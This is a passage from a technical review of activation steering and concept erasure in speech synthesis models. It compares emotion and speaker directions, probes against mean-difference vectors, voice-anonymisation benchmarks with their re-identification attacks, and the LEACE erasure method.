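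SIM mostly does not measure speech rate and pitch variation, which an emotional edit changes. Its scores are therefore better evidence that the speaker's timbre was preserved than that a friend would still recognise their manner of speaking.

Xie and colleagues also erase emotions, which is the closest experiment to TruS, with the roles of voice and emotion swapped. They use projection removal at a strength of 2.5. Before rescaling, this turns a component of 4 along the emotion vector into −6, so the edit overshoots badly if neutral speech sits near zero. Yet listeners rated the F5-TTS version 4.02 out of 5 for how completely the emotion was removed, compared with 1.21 without steering. The unedited layers may restore some of what the edit removes, as may also happen with TruS. Xie and colleagues don't report speaker similarity or WER for erasure, so we don't know what else it removed.

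### Two places to steer in CosyVoice2

CosyVoice2 allows a cleaner test, because the reference clip enters its two parts separately. Wang, Tan and colleagues gave an emotional clip to one part and a neutral clip to the other, and measured how much the speech differed between emotions. They used the concordance correlation, which is 1 when two curves are identical, so lower values mean that the emotions sound more distinct:

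| Part that receives the emotional clip | Agreement of pitch curves | Agreement of loudness curves | Spread of speaking rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.109 | 0.308 | 0.691 |
| Flow matching | 0.305 | 0.737 | 0.518 |

The language model clearly has more influence on delivery. But Wang, Tan and colleagues overstate this when they suggest that the flow-matching part doesn't alter prosody, because pitch curves with an agreement of 0.305 are still very different. Some of that difference may be random variation between runs. Repeating the neutral condition with different random seeds would show how much.

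They also rebuilt EmoSteer-TTS on CosyVoice2, using the same recordings for its vectors as for their own. The task was to produce mixed emotions, and emotion2vec estimated the probability of the target emotions. The fairest comparison is between settings that produce about the same amount of emotion:

| Test set | Part steered | Strength | Target emotion probability | SIM | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
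| CREMA-D | None | – | 0.065 | 0.871 | 1.07 |
| CREMA-D | Language model | 5 | 0.149 | 0.870 | 0.78 |
| CREMA-D | Flow matching | 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.83 |
| IEMOCAP | None | – | 0.197 | 0.888 | 6.70 |
| IEMOCAP | Language model | 5 | 0.253 | 0.890 | 6.27 |
| IEMOCAP | Flow matching | 1.5 | 0.257 | 0.869 | 6.33 |

Steering the flow-matching part lowers speaker similarity by 0.035 on CREMA-D and 0.019 on IEMOCAP, while steering the language model barely lowers it. Wang, Tan and colleagues emphasise the larger losses at strength 2 (0.064 and 0.044), but on both test sets strength 1.5 already produces at least as much emotion as their own method. Steering both parts at once works poorly, and at strength 2.5 it raised the word error rate on IEMOCAP to 20.93 per cent.

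The design of CosyVoice2 explains much of this. Its language model doesn't receive a speaker embedding, while the flow-matching part receives both the embedding and the reference speech. An edit to the language model can therefore change the delivery while the flow-matching part still supplies the timbre. Speaker similarity would stay high after such an edit even if emotion and voice overlapped completely inside the flow-matching part. F5-TTS has only one network, so no later part supplies the timbre after an edit.

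Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, looked for the overlap directly. (Their steering results repeat those from CoCoEmo, so they aren't a replication.) They trained linear probes to tell five emotions apart, then tested them on new clips of the training speakers and on speakers the probes had never encountered:

| Part of CosyVoice2 | Same speakers | New speakers | Difference | Reported average gap |
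|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Flow matching | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The last two columns differ because the accuracies come from the best layer, while the reported gaps are averages over all layers and flow steps. The figures are consistent, and they imply a typical flow-matching layer transfers worse to new speakers than the best layer does.

Guessing would score about 0.20. The language-model probes keep 85 per cent of their accuracy above that level on new speakers, and the flow-matching probes keep 61 per cent. The exact numbers depend on very few people, though. The test on new speakers used 4,530 clips, and each ESD speaker recorded 1,750, so it can include at most two complete ESD speakers, who probably supplied most of the clips.

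If the cues for anger differ between speakers, an average anger vector will capture only part of a new speaker's anger and change something else as well. Removing a voice in these layers could also disturb how that speaker expresses emotion. This is a concern for TruS, but CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS could easily organise emotion differently. CosyVoice2's flow-matching part receives tokens that already contain much of the delivery, while F5-TTS has to produce words, delivery and voice in the same layers.

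### Perpendicular directions can still mix

*DUET* seems to suggest the opposite, because it found emotion and speaker directions to be nearly independent. In F5-TTS, the average cosine between the emotion probe's directions and the speaker probe's was only 0.029, about what random directions would give.

However, badly estimated directions would give the same result, because noise makes any two directions nearly perpendicular. One could check this by training each probe twice, on separate halves of the data. The 0.029 is good evidence of independence if the two emotion probes have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, but very weak evidence if their cosine is 0.05.

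The poor transfer in CosyVoice2 could occur even if the emotion and speaker directions were exactly at right angles. Suppose that two speakers' voices differ along x, and that anger moves one speaker's activations along y and the other's along z. The average anger direction lies between y and z, at right angles to x. Yet a probe trained on only one speaker can't detect anger in the other, and the average vector moves each speaker's activations partly in the direction of the other's anger.

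Wang, Bailey and Dang suggest subtracting the speaker directions from the emotion vector. In this example that would change nothing, because the emotion vector is already perpendicular to the speaker directions. A vector that depends on the speaker would work better, but it would require emotional recordings of each person or a way to predict how they sound when angry.

Measuring the voice after steering would be the best test of whether the speaker is preserved, but DUET's evaluation concentrates on emotion and includes neither speaker similarity nor word error rate (WER). On ESD, recognisers identified the intended emotion in 75 per cent of happy clips, 79 per cent of sad ones and 41 per cent of angry ones. DUET attributes the weaker result for anger to the sharp onsets and abrupt rhythm changes of angry speech, which a constant edit over the whole utterance can't reproduce. These scores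 depend partly on a second technique, which adjusts the spectrogram using an emotion recogniser's gradient. With steering alone, the average fell from 64.9 to 45.4 per cent.

### Vectors from recordings and from generated speech

One can collect activations while a model processes a real recording or while it generates new speech. DUET compared emotion directions from the two procedures. In GradTTS and Matcha-TTS, which generate speech from text alone, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.03. A vector from recordings would therefore be nearly perpendicular to the direction needed to steer these systems. In F5-TTS, the two directions aligned well.

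The difference makes sense because F5-TTS always takes a reference clip as input, so processing a recording is part of normal generation. GradTTS and Matcha-TTS never take one, and a recording may put them in a state that doesn't occur during normal generation.

Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, studied the melody at the end of a sentence, which falls in "It's Marilyn." and rises in "It's Marilyn?". In CSM and Fish Audio S2, two systems that take a voice prompt, vectors from human recordings again aligned with vectors from generated speech, much more closely than vectors with shuffled labels did.

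This makes the choice between reference frames and newly generated frames somewhat less worrying for TruS. But these comparisons are about emotion and intonation, and a voice vector could behave differently.

### Why a readable attribute can be hard to steer

A probe looks for the direction that best separates two groups, while steering needs a direction that changes the output in the right way. An example with pitch shows how these can differ. Let an activation contain two numbers, the speaker's current pitch and their usual pitch, and suppose that anger raises the current pitch by 1:

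| | Current pitch | Usual pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker A, calm | 3 | 3 |
| Speaker A, angry | 4 | 3 |
| Speaker B, calm | 6 | 6 |
| Speaker B, angry | 7 | 6 |

Current pitch alone is a poor sign of anger, because calm speaker B has a higher pitch than angry speaker A. Subtracting usual pitch from current pitch cancels the differences between speakers and separates angry from calm perfectly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to a calm activation also lowers the speaker's usual pitch, which is part of who they are. The mean difference between angry and calm activations is (1, 0), so adding it changes the current pitch and leaves the usual pitch alone.

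In general, the best linear probe (for two groups that vary in the same way) is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two groups, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which this variation is large. When activations vary equally and independently in all directions, the probe and the mean difference point in the same direction.

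Vigneaux and Cole measured the consequences in speech, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the melody moves fully to the other type. Steering along a probe direction, at its most effective strength, scored 0.05 in CSM and 0.14 in Fish Audio S2. Steering along the mean difference scored 0.74 and 0.76, but it degraded the voice when pushing questions towards statements. Vectors from human recordings, applied while the model was generating, did better, moving 56 to 72 per cent of recordings to the other type with a small drop in predicted naturalness. They also worked on speakers whose recordings hadn't contributed to the vector.

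Language models show the same pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

With a small λ the direction is close to the probe, and with a large λ it is close to the mean difference. The comparison held side effects on unrelated text equal, so that no direction could look better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and attribute. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matched texts.

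This also complicates DUET's measurement. In the pitch example, a speaker probe would measure the usual pitch, (0, 1). Its cosine is −0.71 with the anger probe but 0 with the mean difference. Two probes can therefore overlap even when steering with the mean difference would leave the speaker unchanged. They can also have no overlap when steering would change the speaker. A better test is to move activations along the steering vector and check how much the speaker probe's output changes.

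Probes are more useful for choosing a layer. In DUET's tests on F5-TTS, probe accuracy and steering success both peaked at layer 16. In CosyVoice2 the relationship was weaker, with a correlation of 0.51 across layers. IndexTTS2 is a partial exception, because emotion is easy to read in its earliest layers but Wang, Tan and colleagues found steering there fairly ineffective. They suggest that the model's built-in emotion input keeps flowing into later layers and overrides the edit.

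The effect of steering on individual cases can be just as unpredictable. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation in a medical language model between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer language models well even though standard decoding tools can't read the task from them.

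### When different emotions share a vector

Mean differences have their own weakness, which Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found in Moshi, a "full-duplex" speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built vectors for four emotions from the ten English speakers in ESD and used them to steer Moshi while it spoke 720 fixed sentences. Emotion2vec then estimated the probability of each emotion:

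| Steering vector | Probability of intended emotion | Strongest other emotion | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.3 |
| Angry | 0.177 | Happy, 0.328 | 32.2 |
| Happy | 0.481 | Surprised, 0.276 | 61.8 |
| Sad | 0.650 | Happy, 0.037 | 51.4 |
| Surprised | 0.136 | Happy, 0.463 | 71.5 |

With the vectors for anger and surprise, emotion2vec gave happiness a higher average probability than the intended emotion. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotion, so this wasn't just a response to any disturbance. Moshi's activations did contain information that distinguishes these emotions, since a probe at layer 24 told angry, happy and surprised speech apart in new speakers with 68 per cent accuracy, against 33 per cent by chance.

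Similarities between the vectors explain most of the confusion. Kuli built each vector twice, from separate halves of the speakers. The two versions of the angry vector had a cosine of 0.65, and the angry vector from one half had a cosine of 0.60 with the surprise vector from the other. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. In both cases, vectors for different emotions were almost as similar as vectors for the same emotion. The two versions of the sad vector were far more similar to each other than to any other vector, and the sad vector was the only one that worked really well. This check requires no generated audio, so it takes little compute to predict which vectors are likely to fail.

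Suppose that, relative to neutral speech, angry activations average (5, 1) and happy ones (5, −1). The first number is something like arousal, which both emotions share, and the second distinguishes them. A probe can tell the emotions apart using the second number alone. But the two steering vectors have a cosine of 0.92, and adding either one mostly adds arousal. The emotion a listener hears then depends on how extra arousal tends to affect the model's speech. In Moshi, it seems to make the speech sound happy.

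Kuli tried to fix this by removing the shared direction from the vectors, then rescaling them to the same length. Removing half of it raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288, and lowered happiness from 0.334 to 0.162 and WER from 32.2 to 22.6 per cent. Removing all of it lowered anger to 0.016. In the example, removing all of it leaves (0, 1), which distinguishes anger from happiness but contains no arousal, and anger without arousal doesn't sound angry. Surprise got worse with any amount of removal, so the shared direction can't be the only problem with surprise.

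Moshi's own limits also contribute. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through the model's output stage, the probability of anger fell from 0.79 to 0.32, so even a perfect vector might not produce convincing anger. Surprise fell only from 0.59 to 0.46, so the failure to produce surprise is more likely due to the vector.

Vectors built from the same ten speakers were more alike than vectors built from different speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to speaker identity. That attribution needs qualifying, because if each speaker contributes equally to the emotional and neutral averages, the constant part of their voice cancels. The vectors still contain the ways these ten people depart from their neutral speech, along with any peculiarities of the neutral recordings, which every vector shares.

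The study covers one model and one collection of recordings. It uses a compressed version of Moshi that got about a quarter of the words wrong before steering, and it measures emotion only with emotion2vec. The experiment explains why an emotion vector can miss its target, but it doesn't show whether Moshi's voice stays the same, because Kuli didn't measure speaker similarity.

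## What identifies a speaker: evidence from speech encoders and anonymised recordings

An edit can hide a speaker while keeping their prosody only to the extent that the prosody doesn't identify them. Evidence on this comes from research on speech encoders, which are networks that turn recordings into activations for other systems to use, and on voice anonymisation, which replaces the speaker's voice in an existing recording.

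Together, these findings suggest that a speaker's voice can be separated fairly well from the words, but that timing and pitch also help identify the person. How much they help is less certain, because the most dramatic results partly reflect what people were reading.

### Speakers and speech sounds in separate directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied encoders that had learned from audiobooks by predicting the next moments of audio, without transcripts. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones (speech sounds, such as "s" or "ee"), and found the main directions in which each set of averages varied. In the largest encoder, each of the top 20 speaker directions had, on average, a cosine of only 0.13 with its closest phone direction.

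Chance alone would give about 0.11 in this 512-dimensional encoder, so removing the speaker directions is a better test. Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions by projection at strength 1. A probe's error rate for speakers rose from 0.45 to 82.30 per cent, while its error rate for phones rose only from 25.18 to 25.37 per cent. With directions learned from 251 other people, the speaker error rate reached 65.52 per cent.

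The words survive, but so does some information about the speaker. The probe still identified the right speaker in 18 per cent of cases, or 34 per cent with the other people's directions, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing among 40 speakers. It used only a single frame, a hundredth of a second of speech. A recogniser that combines the hundreds of frames in a sentence would probably do much better.

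*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) supports the separation of speaker and phonetic information in more encoders. It also suggests that phone recognition may depend even more on how evenly an encoder spreads phones across directions than on this separation. Neither result covers prosody, which is harder to separate from the speaker than words are.

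### Neurons that serve both speaker and emotion

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, the part of the network that TruS also edits. They found neurons that respond to particular groups of voices or speech sounds, then deleted about 70 per cent of the feed-forward weights, either sparing those neurons or not. For the encoder wav2vec 2.0, the results were:

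| Test | Nothing deleted | Ordinary deletion | Selected neurons spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | 75.18 | 63.42 | 70.67 |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy (%) | 63.43 | 60.77 | 62.89 |
| Phone recognition, error rate (%) | 5.74 | 11.17 | 11.26 |

Sparing the neurons recovered more than half of the lost speaker accuracy and most of the lost emotion accuracy, but none of the lost phone accuracy. Some of these neurons therefore seem to support both speaker and emotion recognition.

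Sharing neurons between attributes would be a serious problem for a method that switches neurons off, but not necessarily for steering. Suppose a change of voice shifts the activations of two neurons by (1, 1) and a change of emotion shifts them by (1, −1). Both attributes use both neurons, but their directions are perpendicular, so projection removal could delete one attribute and keep the other.

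The groups of voices were also very broad. When the voices were split into two groups, one was 97 per cent male and the other 90 per cent female, so the selected neurons may have more to do with gender than with individual identity, which is a different thing to remove. Wang, Pine and Geng (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Lingual Voice Conversion Methods for Anonymizing Low-Resource Text-to-Speech*, steered StyleTTS2 along the mean difference between male and female speakers of Plains Cree. Similarity to the original speakers fell only from 0.87 to 0.81 for men and 0.85 for women, compared with 0.63 when they used other people's clips.

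### Why readable information can be a small part of an activation

A probe can identify speakers almost perfectly even when speaker identity accounts for very little of the variance in the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is always 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another, and the second varies by about 10 from frame to frame for other reasons. A probe can tell the speakers apart every time from the first number, but the difference between them makes up only about 0.01 per cent of the variance.

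*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses an "encoding probe", which predicts the activation from a description of the audio, including its acoustics, its phones and a label for the speaker. An ordinary probe works in the opposite direction. Leaving out one part of the description and measuring how much worse the prediction gets shows how much that part contributes by itself.

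In wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified speakers with 94.5 per cent accuracy and phones with 70.3 per cent. But leaving out the speaker label hurt the encoding probe less than leaving out either the acoustics or the phones. The speaker label dominated only after the encoder was trained to identify speakers, and then it accounted for almost everything in the top layers.

The method probably understates how much of the activation depends on the speaker, because the acoustic description includes pitch and formants, which also differ between speakers. If a speaker has a deep voice, for example, the pitch measurements can capture that even without the speaker label. The result therefore measures only what the label adds to pitch, formants and phones.

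If identity takes up little of the activation, removing it by steering needn't disturb much else, but even a very small amount left behind can be enough to identify someone.

How easily a speaker can be identified also depends on the layer. Shen and colleagues found that speakers became easier to identify towards the later layers of the original encoder, but harder in a version trained to transcribe speech. Ok and colleagues found a similar decline when they tested whether a probe could tell that a speaker had been in a recogniser's training data. In the early layers the probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time even for a model that had never trained on those speakers, so it must have been using ordinary differences between voices. At layer 6 its accuracy for that model fell to 52 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the model that had trained on them.

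### How the VoicePrivacy challenge tests anonymisation

Anonymisation offers a more direct test, because researchers can check whether someone can still identify the speaker in the finished audio. The VoicePrivacy challenge compares systems that replace the voice but should keep the words and emotion. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the 2024 procedure:

1. The system anonymises each recording separately. It can pick a new artificial voice each time or give everyone the same one.
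2. An attacker has the same system and several recordings of each suspect, and anonymises those recordings as well.
3. The attacker also anonymises about 360 hours of speech by 921 other people and trains a new speaker-embedding network on the result.
4. The attacker compares embeddings of the suspects' recordings with those of the protected ones. The equal error rate (EER) measures privacy, and 50 per cent means the attacker can only guess.
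5. Two recognisers trained on ordinary speech measure what survived. One transcribes the words, which gives the word error rate (WER). The other sorts clips into neutral, sad, angry and happy, and its score is the average share it gets right for each emotion. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

*Listen to the Features* (2026) explains that the 2026 challenge keeps this kind of attacker. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much retraining the attacker matters in its test of Stream-Voice-Anon, an earlier real-time anonymiser. Stream-Voice-Anon appeared to anonymise speech almost perfectly against an attacker trained on ordinary speech, with an EER of 47.19 per cent, but the EER fell to 15.92 per cent against a retrained attacker.

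The speaker similarity scores for TruS come from a network trained on ordinary speech, so they resemble the weaker attack. A network trained on steered speech might recognise opt-out speakers much more easily. A trace that only such a network can find does little harm to someone who wants to prevent impersonation, because they care mostly about whether the speech fools people and ordinary voice-verification systems. The same trace could be disastrous for someone who wants to stay anonymous.

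### Emotion lost as privacy rises

The 2024 challenge attracted 36 systems. Three of them show the range of results:

| System | How it works | EER (%) | Emotion recall (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recordings | 4.6 | 71 | 1.85 |
| T9 | Blends other people's speech features, then adds emotion features from the original | 34.5 | 61 | 2.37 |
| T8-5 | Uses T8-1 for 60 per cent of recordings and a voice converter for the rest | 41.3 | 47 | 3.2 |
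| T8-1 | Transcribes the recording and has a synthesiser read the text | 49.5 | 30.6 | 3.75 |

T8-1 removes the speaker's voice almost perfectly because it keeps only the text. This also removes the emotion, and the emotion recogniser identified almost none of the sad clips. T8-5 looks like a compromise because its average combines two very different levels of protection. For 40 per cent of recordings it uses a kind of voice converter that typically gives weak protection by itself, with an equal error rate (EER) of no more than 10 per cent.

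The systems in this table that provide more privacy preserve less emotion, but some of that loss is avoidable. B3, one of the challenge's baseline systems, multiplies the pitch and loudness of every phone by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Its emotion recall was at most 38 per cent and its EER only 27 to 28 per cent, so T9 beats it on both. If the overlap between identity and emotion were the only constraint, no system could beat another on both measures, so some of the loss must come from crude methods.

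Some of the measured loss of emotion may also come from the emotion recogniser used in the test. It was trained on natural speech, so it could misjudge the emotion in synthetic speech even when a person would still hear it.

The privacy scores, however, are too optimistic. In a later competition for attackers, researchers did much better against four systems that had previously scored error rates of at least 40 per cent. Tomashenko and colleagues report the new error rates as 20 per cent or more in one passage and below 20 per cent in another, so they were presumably close to 20 per cent. The systems' ranking also changed.

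### LiveAnon

LiveAnon anonymises speech in real time, with a delay of about half a second. It passes the recording through an encoder trained to transcribe speech, and an audio language model then generates the same content in a fixed replacement voice. The language model uses the encoder's activations directly, whereas Stream-Voice-Anon first compresses the content into discrete tokens, which can discard emotion along with the voice.

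Kim, Kim and colleagues trained probes on the content features of LiveAnon and Stream-Voice-Anon. The probes recognised emotion with an average recall of 55.17 per cent for LiveAnon and 39.95 per cent for Stream-Voice-Anon. They identified speakers with an accuracy of 28.75 per cent for LiveAnon and 32.50 per cent for Stream-Voice-Anon. LiveAnon's features therefore seem to contain more information about emotion and slightly less about identity.

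The gain in emotion is large, but the difference in speaker accuracy may be noise. Both speaker scores are multiples of 1/80, so the test may have used as few as two clips for each of the 40 speakers. In that case, the two systems would differ by three clips. Both score well above the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing, so the features of both still contain a good deal of information about the speaker's identity.

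These probes examine an intermediate stage. In the finished speech, the advantage in emotion shrinks and the advantage in privacy grows:

| Measure | Stream-Voice-Anon | LiveAnon |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recall, content features (%) | 39.95 | 55.17 |
| Emotion recall, finished speech (%) | 39.71 | 44.09 |
| Speaker accuracy, content features (%) | 32.50 | 28.75 |
| EER, finished speech, 2024 attacker (%) | 15.92 | 32.28 |

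Much of the emotion in LiveAnon's features apparently doesn't reach the listener. A small difference in what a probe can detect also coincided with a doubling of the EER, so probes are a poor substitute for testing the output.

Against the stronger attacker from the 2026 challenge, LiveAnon's EER falls to 17.99 per cent. None of the four challenge baselines in the same test exceeded 18.55 per cent. The baseline that kept emotion best, with a recall of 54.59 per cent, gave almost no protection, with an EER of 3.98 per cent.

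### Identifying people by their timing

Many anonymisers copy the timing of the original speech. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi showed in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification* (2024) that the average length of each phone (speech sound) in a person's speech reveals some of their identity. They built a much stronger attack in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025).

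The new attack converts each recording into a list of phones and their lengths. The word "cat" might become "k" for 6 frames, "a" for 12 and "t" for 8. A network learns to identify 2,338 audiobook readers from these lists, without pitch, loudness or timbre, and then compares new speakers. It doesn't need retraining for each anonymiser.

The researchers tested it on speech from B3, which changes the voice, pitch and loudness but keeps the length of every phone. The EERs were:

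| Recordings of each speaker | Timing only, original speech (%) | Timing only, anonymised speech (%) | Full audio, anonymised speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

With eight recordings on each side of the comparison, the timing attack did nearly as well as a retrained attacker that had the full audio. Comparing average phone lengths gave an EER of 25.9 per cent on the same anonymised speech. At face value, this would mean that keeping a speaker's exact timing makes them almost completely identifiable.

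But the list also contains the phones themselves, and readers in LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used here, mostly read different books. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, ran a similar attack with and without the durations. They also tried it on EdAcc, a collection of spontaneous conversations. The EERs for original speech were:

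| What the attacker receives | LibriSpeech (%) | EdAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Phones and their durations | 23.7 | 39.0 |
| Phones only | 30.4 | 42.1 |

Phones alone lower the EER on LibriSpeech from 50 to 30.4 per cent, and adding durations lowers it by only another 6.7 points. About three-quarters of the attack's success therefore comes from what people said. The speaker who was easiest to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, which has an unusual vocabulary.

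The EdAcc results suggest that timing identifies people only weakly in conversation, at least from a single recording. They may understate the risk, though, because the network was trained on audiobooks and would probably have done better with more conversational speech.

Comparing average durations doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Franzreb and colleagues cite an experiment that tested such a comparison on speech synthesised from transcripts, which had none of the speakers' own timing. With 60 recordings per person, the EER was 26 per cent.

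Evidence from the words also builds up over eight recordings, so it is unclear how much of the 3.9 per cent result is due to timing. One could find out by repeating the attack on people who all read the same sentences, as the actors in CREMA-D do.

### Pitch and other habits

Pitch alone also identifies people well. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) reports that a network given only the pitch curve of the original speech identified the speaker with 78.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.3 per cent from the full spectrogram. Two of the three anonymisers in the study take their prosody directly from this curve.

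The raw pitch curve includes the speaker's average pitch, so the test doesn't show how well the rises and falls alone identify the speaker. The third anonymiser uses a learned summary of the prosody instead of the raw curve. Further training cut the accuracy of a speaker probe on that summary from 36.9 to 9.3 per cent, so at least some information about the speaker's identity can be removed from a prosody representation.

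*Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* (2026) measures how well pitch curves survive anonymisation by aligning the original and anonymised recordings in time, rescaling both curves to the same average and spread, and computing their correlation. A system could therefore score perfectly while changing a person's speaking rate and average pitch, two of the more obvious clues to their identity. Even so, the systems that controlled prosody kept pitch and loudness best, and the paper describes this as consistent with earlier evidence of a trade-off between preserving prosody and anonymity.

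A test's ability to detect such clues depends on the embedding it uses. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026), the EER for B3 was 45.7 per cent with the challenge's usual kind of embedding, which mostly captures timbre, and 34.7 per cent with another. The paper attributes such gaps to prosody, rhythm, speaking style and especially accent, which anonymisers change less than timbre.

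"Keep the prosody" is too broad a goal for an anonymiser. It can keep the slower pace of a sad sentence and still hide the speaker, but it probably can't hide them if it keeps the exact length of every speech sound, at least for someone with many recordings online. An anonymiser could shift a person's usual pitch and sound lengths to those of another voice and keep each sentence's departures from them, but it would need several recordings to learn what is usual for that person. It would also keep any personal way of sounding sad, which could help identify the speaker.

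### When a model recognises the person and not the condition

Speaker identity can also distort the measurement of other attributes. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that detect depression from speech, using 6,545 segments from interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom met the threshold for depression.

Each model was trained on 5,117 segments and tested on the same 714 segments from 38 people. The training segments either all came from the other 151 people or included 714 from different parts of the interviews with the 38 test speakers. Both training sets were the same size, so only the overlap in speakers could explain a difference in results.

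A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 detected depression with 97.65 per cent accuracy when the training and test sets shared speakers, but only 58.74 per cent when the test speakers were new. About 70 per cent of the participants were not depressed, so answering "not depressed" every time might well have been more accurate than the model was on new speakers.

This is because each person gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises the voice can output the label it learned for that person without detecting any sign of depression. The model with 97.65 per cent accuracy also identified the speaker 90.95 per cent of the time, against 2.63 per cent by chance. If it output the learned label whenever it recognised the speaker, and was right 60 per cent of the time otherwise, it would score 90.95 + 0.6 × 9.05, or about 96 per cent, which is close to its actual accuracy.

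Recognising the speaker isn't always enough to detect depression accurately, however. When Yeh and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, speaker accuracy was even higher, at 95.94 per cent, but depression accuracy was 76.75 per cent. The encoder's output contained the speaker's identity, but the classifier apparently couldn't make full use of it to detect depression.

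They also tried adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when a second classifier can identify the speaker. Speaker accuracy fell to 67.25 per cent, but depression accuracy with shared speakers stayed at 94.78 per cent, above the 87 per cent or so that the same calculation would now predict. The model may have confused people who had the same depression label, or kept traces of identity that the speaker classifier missed. On new speakers, depression accuracy rose only to 62.36 per cent.

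An emotion recogniser that relies on speaker identity could mislead a test of anonymisation or steering. Suppose the recogniser is tested on the same actors it was trained on, and has learned that one of them is usually angry. Removing that actor's voice would lower its score even if the anger were intact, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish lost emotion from lost identity. VoicePrivacy avoids this by training its emotion recogniser on eight actors and testing it on two others.

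## When the target and a wanted attribute go together: chest tubes in X-ray embeddings

In the speech cases, a badly estimated vector and a real link between attributes often explain the damage equally well. Hospital X-rays allow a cleaner test, because experts have labelled thousands of them for both an attribute to remove and one to keep. The edit is also simpler. It is a single linear map applied to a finished embedding, so no later layers can undo it or spread its effects.

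In X-ray embeddings, we can distinguish two problems that are hard to tell apart in speech. A suitable map can remove one attribute and keep another even if their directions overlap. But if the attributes themselves tend to occur together, no map can hide the target attribute both in the whole population and among people who share the preserved attribute without also giving up the preserved attribute.

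### The smallest edit that erases an attribute

An activation linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor can guess the attribute from it better than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this is equivalent to a simple condition on averages. For activations X and an attribute Z that is either 1 or 0, the condition is

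average(X | Z = 1) = average(X | Z = 0), which is the same as Cov(X, Z) = 0.

If the two averages are equal, convexity (Jensen's inequality) means that a linear predictor does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its group's average. It would then give the same output for every example, so it can't beat a constant predictor. If the averages differ, a predictor can beat a constant by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference. The covariance version follows because Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of examples with the attribute and δ is the difference between the averages.

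This δ is the mean-difference steering vector before scaling, so a linear map P erases the attribute whenever Pδ = 0. Projection removal along δ meets this condition at strength 1, but TruS uses a strength of 1.2, which overshoots. Many other maps also meet the condition, and they differ in how much else they change.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the map with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no attribute it is

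r(x) = x − δ · w·(x − μ) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Up to scale, w is the best linear probe from the emotion experiments. LEACE therefore uses the probe to measure how much of the attribute an activation contains, and the mean difference to take it out. The derivation is short:

1. The part that the map removes, R = X − r(X), must account for all of the covariance with Z, so Cov(R, Z) = Cov(X, Z).
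2. R is a linear function of X. Its covariance with Z therefore equals its covariance with Ẑ, the best linear prediction of Z from X, because the error of that prediction is uncorrelated with X.
3. Among all quantities with a given covariance with Ẑ, a multiple of Ẑ has the smallest variance.
4. Every entry of R should therefore be a multiple of Ẑ, measured from its average. The weights in Ẑ are proportional to w, and choosing the multiples that satisfy step 1 gives the formula.

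If activations average to zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, then w = δ and the formula reduces to projection removal, which is the *MidSteer* result described in the background. Otherwise, projection removal still erases the linear trace but changes the activations more than necessary. The same is true of the correction Yang and Hansen use to remove accent from speaker embeddings.

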